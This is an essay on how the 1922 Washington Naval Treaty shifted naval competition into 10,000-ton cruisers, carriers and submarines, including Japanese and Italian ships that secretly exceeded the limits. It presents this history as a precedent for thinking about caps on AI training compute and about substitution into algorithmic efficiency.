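# Cruiser competition after the Washington Naval Treaty, as a precedent for limits on AI training compute

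## What did the Washington Naval Treaty limit, and what did it leave free?

The United States, the British Empire, Japan, France and Italy signed the Washington Naval Treaty on 6 February 1922. It halted a race in battleships by capping the total tonnage of each power's battle fleet. It did not cap the total tonnage of cruisers, destroyers or submarines, and the navies competed in those ships instead, above all in cruisers of 10,000 tons with 8-inch guns. Three of the five powers agreed to limit them in the London Naval Treaty of 1930.

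### The battleship race

The naval race had begun during the First World War. In 1916 the United States Congress authorised ten battleships, six battle cruisers (ships with guns as heavy as a battleship's but thinner armour and more speed) and more than a hundred smaller vessels. Japan's naval planners wanted eight battleships and eight battle cruisers. According to Hall (1982), in *Britain, America and the Search for Comprehensive Naval Limitation 1927-1936*, Britain had 42 battleships and battle cruisers in service at the start of 1919, the United States 16 and Japan 14. Hall's projected totals for 1923-24, if the three powers finished every ship they had authorised, were 43, 35 and 22, and the American ships would be newer and carry heavier guns.

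Britain therefore led in numbers but was weaker in quality. In March 1921 a member of parliament asked the Admiralty how many ships in each fleet would incorporate the lessons of the war if building went ahead as planned. According to the answer in Hansard (1921), the official record of Parliament, Britain would have one such ship by 1925, the United States eighteen and Japan eleven. Britain could hardly afford to catch up. Somogyi and Blanton (2022), in *The Washington Naval Treaty*, rank money first among the reasons why all five governments were willing to negotiate, and add that a deep recession had made military spending unpopular with American voters too.

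Charles Evans Hughes, the American secretary of state, opened the conference in Washington on 12 November 1921 with a detailed plan, printed two days later in Harding and Hughes's *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1921). The United States had already spent more than 330 million dollars on fifteen unfinished capital ships, and Hughes offered to scrap them all if Britain and Japan made comparable sacrifices. His naval advisers on the General Board, a committee of senior admirals, had proposed building until the American and British battle fleets reached 1,000,000 tons each and the Japanese 600,000, according to Braisted's *On the General Board of the Navy, Admiral Hilary Jones* (1991). Hughes proposed stopping at about half those levels. He based each navy's share on its existing strength, including partly built ships, which gave a ratio of 5:5:3 for the United States, Britain and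 Japan.

### The limits on capital ships

The limits in *Treaty Between the United States of America, the British Empire, France, Italy* (1922), published in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States*, depended on the definition of a capital ship. The treaty defined it as any future warship, other than an aircraft carrier, that displaced more than 10,000 tons or carried a gun of more than 8 inches in calibre (the width of the bore). In practice this meant battleships and battle cruisers. Article IV set a maximum total for each power, and Articles V and VI limited individual ships.

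| Type of ship | Total for each power | Largest single ship | Largest gun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital ships | 525,000 tons for the United States and for the British Empire; 315,000 for Japan; 175,000 each for France and Italy | 35,000 tons | 16 inches |
| Aircraft carriers | Separate, smaller totals | 27,000 tons, with exceptions | 8 inches |
| Cruisers, destroyers, submarines | None | 10,000 tons | 8 inches |

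Hughes first proposed 500,000 tons for each of the two largest fleets and 300,000 for Japan (The Spectator, 1921). Somogyi and Blanton mistakenly give these as the treaty's totals. The figures rose because Japan insisted on keeping its new battleship *Mutsu*, and the United States and Britain took new ships in compensation. Japan's admirals also doubted that three-fifths of the American tonnage would be enough in a Pacific war. According to an article from the U.S. Naval Institute, they accepted the ratio in return for a freeze on fortifications and naval bases across much of the Pacific, which would leave an advancing American fleet short of forward bases.

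The totals in Article IV applied to replacement tonnage, so they described the powers' fleets after new ships had replaced old ones. The fleets of 1922 did not match these totals. Britain at first kept 580,450 tons, which would fall only to 558,950 after it completed two new battleships and scrapped four old ones. The United States began with 500,650 tons, which would rise to 525,850 after a similar exchange.

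No power could begin a capital ship before 12 November 1931, except for the two British ships and some French and Italian tonnage that the treaty allowed from 1927. After this pause, which contemporaries called the naval holiday, a navy could replace a ship twenty years after its completion. When rebuilding an old ship, a navy could add up to 3,000 tons for protection against aircraft and submarines. The three largest powers could not thicken side armour or fit larger main guns, with one exception for a British ship whose alterations had already begun.

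These figures depended on an agreed way of weighing a ship. Navies had used different methods, and a warship's weight changes greatly with what she has on board. The treaty therefore introduced standard displacement, the weight of a complete ship ready for sea, with her crew, ammunition and stores but without fuel or reserve feed water (spare water for her boilers). Leaving out fuel favoured ships that had to sail long distances, since the oil they carried did not count against their allowance.

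Ships already complete kept the tonnage their own navies had recorded. Braisted reports that at a conference in 1927 the British revealed they had measured their existing capital ships by an older national method, and that the fleet came to about 604,000 standard tons. The real ratio was therefore nearer to 6:5:3 than to 5:5:3. Even the best-defined limit in the treaty left room for a difference of tens of thousands of tons.

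Each power had to tell the others when it began and finished a replacement capital ship or carrier, and to give the ship's displacement and main dimensions. There were no inspectors, and the reporting duty did not cover cruisers that a navy built for itself.

### The ships below the line

Only two articles restricted the size and armament of auxiliary ships, which here means cruisers, destroyers and submarines. Under Article XI, no power could build or acquire a warship of more than 10,000 tons unless it was a capital ship or a carrier. Under Article XII, no new warship other than a capital ship could carry a gun larger than 8 inches. Cruisers, the largest auxiliary ships, scouted for the battle fleet and also worked far from it, attacking an enemy's merchant ships or protecting their own side's.

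The treaty set both a quantitative and a qualitative limit on battleships, but only a qualitative limit on cruisers. A quantitative limit caps the total tonnage or number of ships of a type, while a qualitative limit caps the size or armament of each ship. Japan's 315,000 tons would make exactly nine battleships of 35,000 tons. A tenth would break the quantitative limit, and a single battleship of 36,000 tons would break the qualitative one even if Japan had tonnage to spare. But a navy could build fifty cruisers of 10,000 tons without breaking any rule, adding 500,000 tons of warships, almost as much as the entire American or British battleship allowance.

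The 10,000-ton line had a second effect, because the treaty counted any larger cruiser as a capital ship. A cruiser of 10,500 tons would have used up battleship tonnage, and no power could have laid her down during the building holiday. Designers therefore had no practical way to exceed 10,000 tons, but governments could build as many ships below that figure as they were willing to pay for.

The negotiators tried to prevent evasion. They barred the powers from preparing merchant ships in peacetime to become warships, except for strengthening the decks to take guns of up to 6 inches. The powers also could not sell or give a warship to a foreign navy, or build one for another country that exceeded the treaty's limits on size or armament for their own ships. The negotiators expected technology to advance, so Article XXI provided for a conference eight years after the treaty took effect to consider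 what changes "possible technical and scientific developments" might require. Hughes had left out naval aircraft from the start because a navy could so easily adapt commercial aircraft that a limit did not seem practicable. Cruisers did not pose this difficulty, since they were large, slow to build and easy to count. They escaped a limit on total tonnage because of how the negotiation went.

### Why the powers agreed no total for auxiliary ships

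Hughes had proposed limiting each navy's total tonnage of auxiliary ships. His plan treated capital-ship tonnage as the measure of a navy's strength and allotted auxiliary tonnage in proportion. Cruisers, destroyers and flotilla leaders (large destroyers that led a group of smaller ones) would together have been limited to 450,000 tons each for the United States and Britain and 270,000 for Japan. Submarines would have had a separate limit of 90,000 tons each for the United States and Britain and 54,000 for Japan. The plan also contained the 8-inch limit on guns, but it did not limit the displacement of a single cruiser. The final treaty limited the size of individual auxiliary ships but dropped the limits on their total tonnage.

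Britain objected first. On 15 November Arthur Balfour, head of the British delegation, accepted the ratio for capital ships. But Douglas records in *The Submarine and the Washington Conference of 1921* that the British wanted to remain free to build cruisers and other auxiliary ships as they chose. Britain had a worldwide empire and needed many ships to escort its trade, while the American navy was mainly concerned with defending the continental United States. Some later histories describe a British counter-proposal of 450,000 tons of cruisers for Britain, 300,000 for the United States and 250,000 for Japan, which the Americans would not accept. The 450,000-ton figure needs some care, because it also appears in Hughes's plan, where it covers destroyers as well as cruisers. Either way, Britain would not accept equality with the United States in cruisers, although it had just conceded equality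 in battleships.

The delegates then turned to submarines, which Germany had used to devastating effect against British shipping during the war. Britain wanted to abolish them. On 22 December Lord Lee, the minister in charge of the Royal Navy, offered to scrap the whole British submarine fleet of 80,000 tons if the other powers would scrap theirs. None agreed. Albert Sarraut, for France, argued that a country without a large battle fleet needed submarines for its defence, and the Italian and Japanese delegates argued much the same. Lee also complained that the American ceilings would let the submarine fleets grow. His figures rested partly on a mix-up between two measures, because the British had counted a submarine's displacement on the surface and the Americans its greater displacement under water.

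On 24 December Hughes proposed a compromise in which Britain and the United States would each reduce their submarine fleets to 60,000 tons, while France, Italy and Japan would keep what they had, which for France was 31,500 tons. The British accepted. The French naval adviser, Admiral de Bon, replied that France needed at least 90 submarines, or 90,000 tons, and referred the offer to Paris. Italy would agree only if it had parity with France, and Japan would not go below the 54,000 tons of the first plan.

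On 28 December France replied that it would accept a limit of 175,000 tons of capital ships, but insisted on at least 90,000 tons of submarines and 350,000 tons of other auxiliary ships. These were very large demands by Hughes's standard of proportion. His plan gave the United States about 0.86 tons of cruisers and destroyers for every ton of battleship in the final treaty, while France wanted two tons of auxiliaries, not counting submarines. Balfour asked why a battle fleet of 175,000 tons needed 90,000 tons of submarines to scout for it, and concluded that France meant to use them against merchant ships. He said that if France built them, Britain would accept no limit on any vessel that could fight submarines, which included cruisers and destroyers. The delegates left the disagreement unresolved that day, and the treaty set no total tonnage for submarines or surface auxiliaries.

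France was commonly blamed for this outcome, which the U.S. Naval Institute's *Submarines and Disarmament Conferences*, an article from a few years later, called unfair because France had not been alone in opposing abolition. On 27 December, the day before the French refusal, Balfour had written to Hughes that merely reducing submarines would not make it safe for Britain to limit the ships that hunted them. Winston Churchill, then in the British cabinet, had sent Balfour a secret dispatch saying that if the conference did not abolish submarines, Britain must have "absolute freedom" over the type and number of all vessels "under, say, 10,000 tons", even if that meant a complete rupture. Since no other power would give up submarines altogether, the British condition was unlikely to be met whatever figure Paris had sent. Douglas calls the submarine the key to any limit on the remaining ships.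 That seems right for the bargaining in December, but it explains less about November, when Britain was already asking for a free hand in cruisers.

Hall argues that a ratio was bound to be harder to agree for cruisers than for battleships, whatever position any one delegation took. Two navies with battle fleets of about equal strength can both feel safe, because the weaker fleet can stay in harbour behind mines and submarines, where the stronger cannot force it to fight. But a single raider can occupy many hunters, so a navy that wants to protect its trade routes needs several times as many ships as the attacker. How many more depends on the length of the routes, the number of bases and whether merchant ships sail in convoy. Each country sees its own cruisers as a defence for its trade and its rival's cruisers as a threat to it, and they cannot both have the superiority they want. Three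 of the powers still agreed on cruiser totals in 1930.

### Where the 10,000-ton, 8-inch line came from

With no prospect of agreeing on a limit for total cruiser tonnage, the committee discussed limits on the size and guns of individual cruisers on the afternoon of 28 December. The 8-inch gun limit had been under discussion since Hughes's speech. Britain proposed the 10,000-ton limit, which suited ships that the Royal Navy already had or was building. The first of the *Hawkins* class, which Britain laid down in 1917, displaced 9,750 tons and carried seven 7.5-inch guns. Britain wanted to keep the class, and limits of 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns were just high enough to allow it.

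She was far from typical. Hall notes that at the end of the war most cruisers in the major navies displaced between 3,000 and 5,000 tons and had 6-inch guns. An 8-inch shell weighed about 250 pounds, against 100 for a 6-inch shell, although a ship could carry more of the smaller guns and fire them faster. The conference's 10,000-ton ceiling was two to three times the size of an ordinary cruiser. A limit near 5,000 tons would have held most navies to the kind of ship they were used to.

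There was little debate, because the figure also suited the other navies. American officers wanted big cruisers that could cross the Pacific without relying on bases along the way, and the United States was already preparing to build ships on the scale of the *Hawkins* class. Hall doubts that long distances required such large ships, pointing out that Britain operated 3,000-ton cruisers over very long ranges and in all climates. Hall thinks the *Hawkins* class was so large simply because Britain wanted bigger and better cruisers than anyone else had. If so, the competition in cruiser size had begun before the treaty, and the conference set the maximum at the size that competition had already reached.

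### Training compute and the naval comparison

One proposal for slowing the development of advanced AI resembles the treaty's limit on battleships. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, usually counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), that a developer's computers perform to train an AI model. A compute cap is a rule that forbids training runs above a set number of operations, or holdings of chips above a set capacity. A ceiling on each training run is a qualitative limit, like the 35,000 tons allowed to a single battleship. A ceiling on a developer's chips is a quantitative limit, like the 525,000 tons allowed to a fleet. Neither ceiling directly limits algorithmic progress, which is improvement in methods that lowers the compute needed to reach a given level of AI capability. Developers under a cap could move money and researchers into finding better methods. This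 would be an example of substitution, in which competition moves from a limited input to one that is not limited. If the research succeeded, developers would get more capability from each operation while the cap stayed the same, which is called an efficiency gain.

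## What cruisers did the five navies build inside the 10,000-ton limit?

Between late 1922 and April 1930 the five navies laid down 48 cruisers with guns of about 8 inches. They designed 42 of them to displace roughly 10,000 tons each, more than twice as much as an ordinary cruiser at the end of the First World War. The nominal displacements of all 48 totaled about 465,000 tons, nearly nine-tenths of the battleship tonnage that the treaty allowed either the British Empire or the United States.

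### Why the maximum became the normal size

The treaty did not limit the total tonnage of cruisers, so building them at 10,000 tons cost a navy nothing but money. Building smaller was also risky, because cruisers often worked alone and far from help, and a captain on a trade route could not choose which enemy he met. An 8-inch gun outranged a 6-inch gun and did more damage with each shell. Since a cruiser might serve for twenty years, a government that ordered one of 6,000 tons was betting that no enemy would send a 10,000-ton ship against it in that time.

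Under the treaty, a navy could in practice answer a 10,000-ton cruiser only with another 10,000-ton cruiser. Before 1922 it could have built a bigger one, but a bigger cruiser now counted as a capital ship and came under the battleship limits. The treaty had also stopped nearly all construction of battle cruisers, the ships best suited to hunting large cruisers. *Treaty Cruisers*, a 1931 U.S. Naval Institute article on the value of the new ships, counted only seven battle cruisers left in the world.

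*Historical Review of Cruiser Characteristics, Roles and Missions* (Sims, Bosworth and colleagues, 2005), a study for the United States Navy, concludes that the limit became both an upper and a lower bound on cruiser designs. American officers had already spent two years designing 10,000-ton cruisers with 8-inch guns, and had decided that nothing smaller was worth building for the distances of the Pacific. According to the 1931 article, however, navies built up to the limit because they felt obliged to own the strongest cruiser the rules permitted and to match their rivals' cruisers.

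The big cruiser was not clearly the better buy. According to the U.S. Naval Institute article, a cruiser with 6-inch guns could fire two to three times as many shots a minute as one with the same number of 8-inch guns. An 8-inch shell was about two and a half times as heavy, so the two ships would fire roughly the same weight of shell each minute. By the article's assessment, the 6-inch ship had the advantage at any range where its shells could penetrate. A Japanese staff study of 1929, which the historian Sadao Asada describes in *From Washington to London*, credited the 8-inch gun with twice the firepower of the 6-inch. The disagreement was partly about range, since the heavier gun was at its best when the enemy could not yet reply effectively. The two types had not yet met in battle, so a cautious navy would choose the bigger gun.

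Britain needed many cruisers to cover its trade routes, so the Admiralty planned a smaller "B" type of about 8,250 tons with six 8-inch guns, intending to build six of them in place of five 10,000-ton "A" ships. By 1929 estimates, six B ships at £1.8 million each would have cost £10.8 million, and five A ships at £2.18 million each would have cost £10.9 million. The six B ships would have carried 36 guns in total, compared with 40 on the five A ships. Britain built thirteen A ships, including two for Australia, and only two B ships. According to Hansard for 23 July 1930, the British Commonwealth had laid down no cruisers with guns of 6.1 inches or less since 1918, while Japan had laid down thirteen, the United States eight, and France and Italy four each. Most of the American and Japanese ships in that count came from designs older than the treaty.

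### The programmes to 1930

Japan moved first, before the treaty existed. The British cruiser *Hawkins*, whose size later suggested the 10,000-ton limit, visited Japan soon after the war. Sims and colleagues write that the Japanese Navy was so impressed that it adopted the 8-inch gun as its standard cruiser weapon. According to a French book on the resulting ships, sold by Avions-Bateaux, the navy approved the *Furutaka* design in August 1921, three months before the Washington conference opened. The designers, Hiraga Yuzuru and Fujimoto Kikuo, aimed to outclass both the *Hawkins* and the American *Omaha* class with a ship of only 7,500 tons. It would carry six 200-millimetre (7.9-inch) guns and reach 35 knots (nautical miles an hour).

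In July 1922, after Japan had signed the treaty but before it ratified it, the navy proposed four cruisers of the full 10,000 tons and two more of the smaller kind. The government authorised them in March 1923. Japan's 10,000-ton programme was the earliest of the five, going by the dates in a design history on the military history site Weapons and Warfare.

Britain soon followed. Its wartime cruisers were small and wearing out, and supporters of a new programme argued that the replacements had to match what other powers were building. The Admiralty wanted seventeen ships of a new County class and planned to start eight in 1924. The Labour government that took office that January approved five, and Australia ordered two more. Sims and colleagues find it "somewhat mysterious" that Britain built such large cruisers so early, given how strongly it later opposed the type. A partial explanation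 is that the Royal Navy had wanted cruisers of this size since 1915, as the *Hawkins* class shows.

Britain laid down its first ship of the new class in September 1924. Japan laid down the *Myoko* and France the *Duquesne* in October, and Italy followed with the *Trento* in February 1925. Designing and funding a cruiser takes a year or more, so these governments must have been responding to published programmes or to the limit itself, rather than to each other's keel-layings. From the limit, every naval staff could infer what a rival's next cruiser would probably look like. France and Italy matched each other most regularly. The treaty had given them equal battleship tonnage, and by mid-1925 each had laid down two fast, lightly protected cruisers.

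| Navy | Class | Ships | Laid down | Main guns | Designed speed (knots) | Side armour (inches) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | *Furutaka* and *Aoba* | 4 | 1922-24 | Six 7.9-inch | About 34.5 | 3 |
| British Empire | County, first group (*Kent*) | 7 | 1924-25 | Eight 8-inch | 31.5 | 1 |
| Japan | *Myoko* | 4 | 1924-25 | Ten 7.9-inch | 35.5 | 4 |
| France | *Duquesne* | 2 | 1924-25 | Eight 8-inch | About 34 | None |
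| Italy | *Trento* | 2 | 1925 | Eight 8-inch | About 35 | 2.75 |
| British Empire | County, later groups (*London*, *Norfolk*) | 6 | 1926-27 | Eight 8-inch | About 32 | 1 |
| France | *Suffren* | 4 | 1926-29 | Eight 8-inch | About 32 | About 2 |
| United States | *Pensacola* | 2 | 1926-27 | Ten 8-inch | 32.5 | 2.5 to 4 |
| Japan | *Takao* | 4 | 1927-28 | Ten 8-inch | 35.5 | 4 to 5 |
| British Empire | *York* (B type) | 2 | 1927-28 | Six 8-inch | About 32 | 3 |
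| United States | *Northampton* | 6 | 1928 | Nine 8-inch | 32.5 | 3 to 3.75 |
| Italy | *Zara* | 4 | 1929-31 | Eight 8-inch | 32 | 6 |

The United States began last, although its officers had been designing such ships since about 1920. According to History of War's *Pensacola Class Cruisers*, the navy's General Board considered designs from 5,000 to 10,000 tons, with 5-inch, 6-inch or 8-inch guns, and the navy insisted that any new cruiser be superior to the *Hawkins* class. Congress authorised eight ships in December 1924. By then, according to Sims and colleagues, there was enough evidence that other powers were willing to begin a race. Builders laid the *Pensacola*'s keel nearly two years later and did not lay the last six keels until 1928.

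The United States was slower to build than Britain and Japan, according to answers given in the House of Commons. In February 1927 the British Empire had eleven cruisers under construction, Japan six and the United States two (Hansard for 23 February 1927). By that November the United States was listed as having eight 10,000-ton cruisers under construction and none complete, although six of the eight were still only on order (Hansard for 23 November 1927). A year later the British Empire had seven 10,000-ton cruisers in service and six under construction, while the United States still had none in service and eight under construction (Hansard for 28 November 1928). According to the same answer, Britain had 51 cruisers of all kinds, down from 112 in 1914, while the American total had fallen only slightly, from 35 to 32.

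Britain slowed its cruiser building just as the United States sped up. In 1927 Britain postponed two planned ships, and that November a member of parliament asked whether reports of a larger American programme were the response. Congress authorised fifteen more cruisers in February 1929. Britain ordered the two postponed ships that May, suspended them in August after a change of government, and cancelled them in January 1930 to save money and make a good impression before the London conference. By April 1930 the United States had laid down ten ships with 8-inch guns, including two of a new *Portland* class.

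### How designers got more from each ton

The easiest way to improve a cruiser inside the limit was to add weight that the treaty did not count. Standard displacement excluded fuel and reserve feed water. The four British ships of the *London* group averaged 9,840 tons by the treaty's measure and 13,315 tons fully loaded, so about a quarter of a loaded ship's weight did not count. The American delegates had pressed for this exemption. Somogyi and Blanton explain that the obvious alternative was to weigh every ship with a fixed fraction of her fuel and stores, but this would have left an American cruiser built to cross the Pacific with less weight for guns and armour than an Italian one built for the Mediterranean. The exemption allowed navies to add range without taking tonnage from anything else, as long as the hull had room for the oil, but it did not make the ships more efficient.

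Designers looked for other weights to exclude from the treaty total. According to Sims and colleagues, American sketch designs carried drinking water in the overhanging rear of the gun turrets, where it balanced the guns without adding to treaty weight. The treaty probably did not allow this, since its definition of displacement excluded reserve water for the boilers but expressly counted fresh water for the crew.

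Designers made real efficiency gains by lightening the ship's structure. Shipbuilders normally bolted armour onto a finished hull, over a teak backing, because drilling through its hardened face would weaken it. Armour attached this way did little to strengthen the hull, and the backing and bolts added weight. In about 1912 British builders found that for armour less than 4 inches thick they could use a tough steel that was hard all the way through, and rivet it into the hull as part of the structure. Japanese designers used this method in the *Yubari*, an experimental cruiser of 3,309 tons begun in 1921, and in the *Furutaka* class. The *Yubari* carried six 5.5-inch guns and reached 34.8 knots on trials.

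American designers had given little thought to saving weight before 1922, and Sims and colleagues report that the treaty suddenly made it a leading concern. Shipyards used electric welding in place of rivets more than they had in earlier American warships, and used aluminium and other light metals where they could. The designers were so afraid of exceeding 10,000 tons that they cut more weight than they needed to. The *Pensacola* weighed about 9,100 tons, which left unused 900 tons that could have gone into armour.

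After saving what weight they could, designers had to choose between guns, speed, armour and range. An American design of November 1923, reproduced in Shipscribe's archive of warship plans as *Photo #: S-584-190*, had twelve 8-inch guns, a speed of 34 knots and no armour except light plating on the conning tower, from which the captain would command in battle. It was still too heavy and too expensive. In about January 1925, the navy's designers used another drawing, Shipscribe's *Photo #: S-584-204*, to show the General Board what it would take to keep down size and cost. This design had nine guns and a speed of 32.8 knots, in a hull twenty feet shorter. The *Pensacola* ended up with ten guns and a designed speed of 32.5 knots.

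A small increase in speed required much more engine power. The *Kent* group had engines of 80,000 horsepower for 31.5 knots, while the *Myoko* class had 130,000 for 35.5 knots. The hulls differed, so the comparison is rough, but the Japanese ships needed about 62 per cent more power to go 13 per cent faster. The Admiralty had at first wanted 33 knots for the *Kent* group, and its chief designer planned to leave out the side armour. They settled on a slower ship with an inch of side plating, which would stop splinters but not shells, and thicker armoured boxes around the ammunition.

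The treaty is largely to blame for these thin sides in the *Kent* group, but not in the three *Duguay-Trouin* class cruisers that France had already begun in 1922. Those ships displaced only 7,250 tons and had 6.1-inch guns. Their designers had 2,750 tons to spare but gave them practically no armour, because the French navy preferred speed.

Published speeds are also hard to compare, because navies tested their ships in different conditions. According to NavWeaps' *US Trial Standards*, the Italian government paid builders a premium for every knot above the contract speed. The builders forced the engines beyond safe limits, and some ships ran their trials without guns on board. The Japanese ran the *Myoko* class about 950 tonnes lighter than their specified trial condition. All four ships reached 35 knots this way, but only two beat the designed 35.5.

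Torpedoes gave a cruiser much more destructive power for their weight than guns did. An 8-inch shell had little chance of piercing a battleship's main armour, but a torpedo exploded below the waterline and could sink any ship. Hiraga persuaded the Japanese naval staff to leave torpedoes out of the *Myoko* class because they could also blow up on board, and the tubes would sit inside the hull above the engines. After he moved on, the navy's torpedo branch had them put back, and later had the number of tubes raised from eight to twelve. The United States, by contrast, had removed the *Pensacola* class's torpedoes by 1936. Japan's torpedoes proved their value in the Battle of the Java Sea in February 1942, when two *Myoko*-class cruisers shot poorly at long range but their torpedoes sank two Dutch cruisers within minutes.

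By the later 1920s several navies had decided that their first treaty cruisers were too fragile. France cut engine power by about a quarter in the *Suffren* class and used the weight saved for side armour, which grew thicker from ship to ship. Italy cut engine power from 150,000 horsepower in the *Trento* class to 95,000 in the *Zara* class, and more than doubled the thickness of the belt, the strip of armour along the waterline. American designers felt that the *Pensacola* gave up too much for her tenth gun. The *Northampton* class had nine guns in three turrets and a higher bow that kept the ships drier in heavy seas, although their armour was not much better. The first designs had not used the 10,000 tons well, and a few years later navies could build better ships within the same limit. American and French designers made further improvements in ships begun after April 1930.

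### The *Pensacola* and the *Myoko* compared

The American *Pensacola* and the Japanese *Myoko* were both designed to carry ten guns within 10,000 tons. The Japanese ships look far superior, mostly because they were heavier.

| | *Pensacola* class | *Myoko* class |
|---|---|---|
| Standard displacement as built | About 9,100 tons | About 11,250 tons |
| Main guns | Ten 8-inch | Ten 7.9-inch |
| Torpedo tubes | Six 21-inch | Twelve 24-inch |
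| Side armour | 2.5 to 4 inches | 4 inches |
| Engine power | 107,000 horsepower | 130,000 horsepower |
| Designed speed | 32.5 knots | 35.5 knots |

Japan reported a displacement of 10,000 tons for the *Myoko* class. At that displacement, a *Myoko* would have had 13 horsepower per ton, compared with 11.8 for the American *Pensacola*. It also had thicker armour than the *Pensacola* over much of its side and twice as many torpedo tubes. A foreign naval officer who believed the reported figure would have concluded that Japanese designers had made a large efficiency gain. The *Myoko* actually displaced about 11,250 tons, so it had 11.6 horsepower per ton, slightly less than the *Pensacola*. It had 0.9 main guns per thousand tons, compared with 1.1 for the *Pensacola*.

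The *Myoko* actually displaced about 2,150 tons more than the *Pensacola*, a difference of 24 per cent. About 900 tons of that was weight the Americans could lawfully have used but did not. The other 1,250 tons put the Japanese ships over the limit. Horsepower and guns are a crude measure of a warship, and the Japanese figures do not include the armour and torpedoes that the extra weight allowed. But they make it hard to attribute most of the *Myoko*'s advantage to better design.

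### Ships that broke the limit

The *Myoko* class exceeded 10,000 tons partly by decision and partly by mistake. Weapons and Warfare gives the ships' weights in trial condition, with two-thirds of the fuel and stores on board. The design that the navy approved in August 1923 came to 11,850 tonnes in that condition, which corresponded to exactly 10,000 tons by the treaty's measure. The naval staff then added torpedoes, heavier anti-aircraft guns and more living space, knowing from its own calculations that these would bring the ship to 12,350 tonnes, about 500 over the limit. When the first ship to be completed, the *Nachi*, ran her trials, she displaced 13,338 tonnes. About a third of the excess was therefore deliberate, and the other 988 tonnes came from errors in estimating or controlling weight. Japan deliberately concealed the excess by reporting the ships as compliant.

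The mistake made the ships float almost four feet deeper than intended, which left only six feet of the armour belt above water amidships and one foot at the ends. In rough weather, battle damage could have let in a great deal of water.

The same designers had underestimated weight before. They planned the *Furutaka* class for 7,100 tons, but the ships came out at nearly 8,000. Sims and colleagues put one of them, the *Kako*, at 9,540 tonnes standard, only just inside the treaty limit, but that figure looks like her trial displacement, which included much of her fuel. Both the *Furutaka* and the *Aoba* classes were overweight but still lawful, because they had been designed so far below the limit. Designing a ship to exactly 10,000 tons left no such margin. Japan began the *Takao* class in 1927, before the *Nachi*'s trials showed how far off the estimates were. The *Takao* ships also came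 out at more than 11,000 tons, and their huge bridges and heavy armament made them top-heavy.

Italy's *Zara* class is a plainer case of deliberate evasion. The naval staff asked for eight 8-inch guns, a speed of 32 knots and a belt 200 millimetres thick, which the designers could not fit into 10,000 tons. They reduced the belt to 150 millimetres, but the design was still too heavy, and the navy built the class anyway. The four ships displaced between 11,300 and 11,750 tons. The earlier *Trento* class had also exceeded the limit, by a few hundred tons. The *Zara* class was the best protected of the cruisers the five powers began before the London treaty, but its armour is poor evidence of what a designer could do with 10,000 tons.

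British, French and American designers generally kept to the limit in the 1920s. Ships of the *Kent* group were each 150 to 250 tons below it when new. In the second half of the 1930s, Britain gave several of them thicker side armour and more anti-aircraft guns. The *Kent* probably ended up between 10,300 and 10,600 tons. By one account, the powers unofficially tolerated an excess of up to 300 tons after a refit.

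With no inspections and no duty to report on cruisers, foreign navies had little chance of proving any of this. They could be unsure even of the number of guns. In 1927 the British government's annual return of foreign fleets listed Japan's 10,000-ton cruisers with eight 8-inch guns each, while unofficial yearbooks listed ten. The Admiralty corrected its figure the following year (Hansard, 1 March 1928). Weight is much harder to judge, because an observer has to work it out from the shape of the hull and the ship's draught, which is how deep she sits in the water. One estimate, in the discussion below Somogyi and Blanton's article, is that a navy could hide an excess of perhaps 30 per cent by publishing a false draught, but that anything more would become obvious. The overruns in the *Zara* and *Myoko* classes were well below that. The British got a close look at one of the Italian ships,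 the *Gorizia*, only in 1936, when an explosion forced her into dry dock at Gibraltar.

### Why Japan treated cruisers as part of its battle line

Japan's naval staff wanted heavy cruisers to make up for its shortfall in battleships, a purpose the British had hardly considered. Since 1907 it had planned on a fleet 70 per cent as strong as the American one, according to The Japan Society's review of Asada's book. The Washington treaty left Japan with ten capital ships to America's eighteen, about 60 per cent by tonnage, as Osprey Publishing's *The Reconstruction of the Battle Fleet of the Imperial Japanese Navy* reports. The treaty kept Japan from building more battleships but let it build as many cruisers as it could afford.

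Japan planned to use its cruisers to help make up the difference. An American fleet coming to relieve the Philippines would have to cross the Pacific, and the Japanese intended to weaken it before the main battle. According to NavWeaps, the plan before the Second World War was for submarines and raiding surface ships to wear down the American fleet on its way. Fast battleships, heavy cruisers and large destroyers would then attack it at night, and the Japanese battle line would engage the remaining ships at dawn. The night fighting would begin at close range, where the Americans could make less use of their heavier guns and torpedoes were more likely to hit. This role explains much about the *Myoko* and *Takao* classes. The British needed cruisers that could patrol distant trade routes for weeks, but the Japanese wanted cruisers that could fight beside battleships, and were willing to break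 the treaty to give them more weapons.

According to Asada, Japanese officers began calling heavy cruisers "semi-capital ships". Admiral Kato Kanji, who became chief of the Naval General Staff, decided that their arrival meant even a 70 per cent ratio was no longer enough. He had previously relied on hard training to make up for smaller numbers, but now thought the navy had relied on it too much. In March 1930 he told the prime minister that if Japan gave way on heavy cruisers, it could not make up for its 60 per cent ratio in battleships when the main fleets met.

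The Japanese also feared American 10,000-ton cruisers. The 1929 staff study pointed out that these ships could steam far enough to link previously isolated bases, from Hawaii and the Aleutians to Samoa, Guam and the Philippines. It concluded that the Pacific had been "seemingly reduced to an American lake". The cruisers' very long range weakened the protection Japan had expected from the freeze on Pacific bases, and the treaty had encouraged that range by not counting fuel toward a ship's displacement.

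American planners had similar ideas. Sims and colleagues write that the treaty turned the cruiser with 8-inch guns into "a kind of junior capital ship". With so few battleships left, an admiral would hesitate to risk one escorting a convoy or bombarding a coast. During the war navies had used old battleships and armoured cruisers for such work, but the conference had many of these scrapped, and the General Board wanted heavy cruisers to fill the gap. The United States was slower to build them, however. When the London conference opened in January 1930, it had one cruiser with guns of about 8 inches in service, while Japan had eight.

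## How did the treaty steer building into aircraft carriers and submarines?

The Washington treaty limited aircraft carriers as well as battleships, although summaries often say it left every type of warship except battleships free. It set a total carrier tonnage for each navy and limited the size and guns of each carrier. It set no total for submarines, which were subject only to the general limits of 10,000 tons per ship and 8-inch guns. Several navies built both types in the 1920s. The treaty did much to encourage the building of the large American and Japanese carriers, but navies would probably have built most of the submarines without it.

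### The limits on carriers

Carriers were still experimental in 1922. Britain had several. The United States was finishing its first, a converted coal ship called the *Langley*, and Japan was building the small *Hosho*. Hughes's opening plan allowed 80,000 tons of carriers each for the United States and Britain and 48,000 for Japan. The final treaty raised these limits by more than two-thirds, to 135,000 and 81,000 tons.

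The new totals were based on the maximum size of a single carrier. Article IX set the ordinary maximum at 27,000 tons, so the United States and Britain could each have five full-size carriers and Japan three. An Italian delegate objected that his country's proposed share would allow only one carrier, when it needed two to keep one always in service. He asked for 54,000 tons, according to *Cruiser Maximum*, a January 1922 press report in Papers Past. Italy and France each got 60,000 tons.

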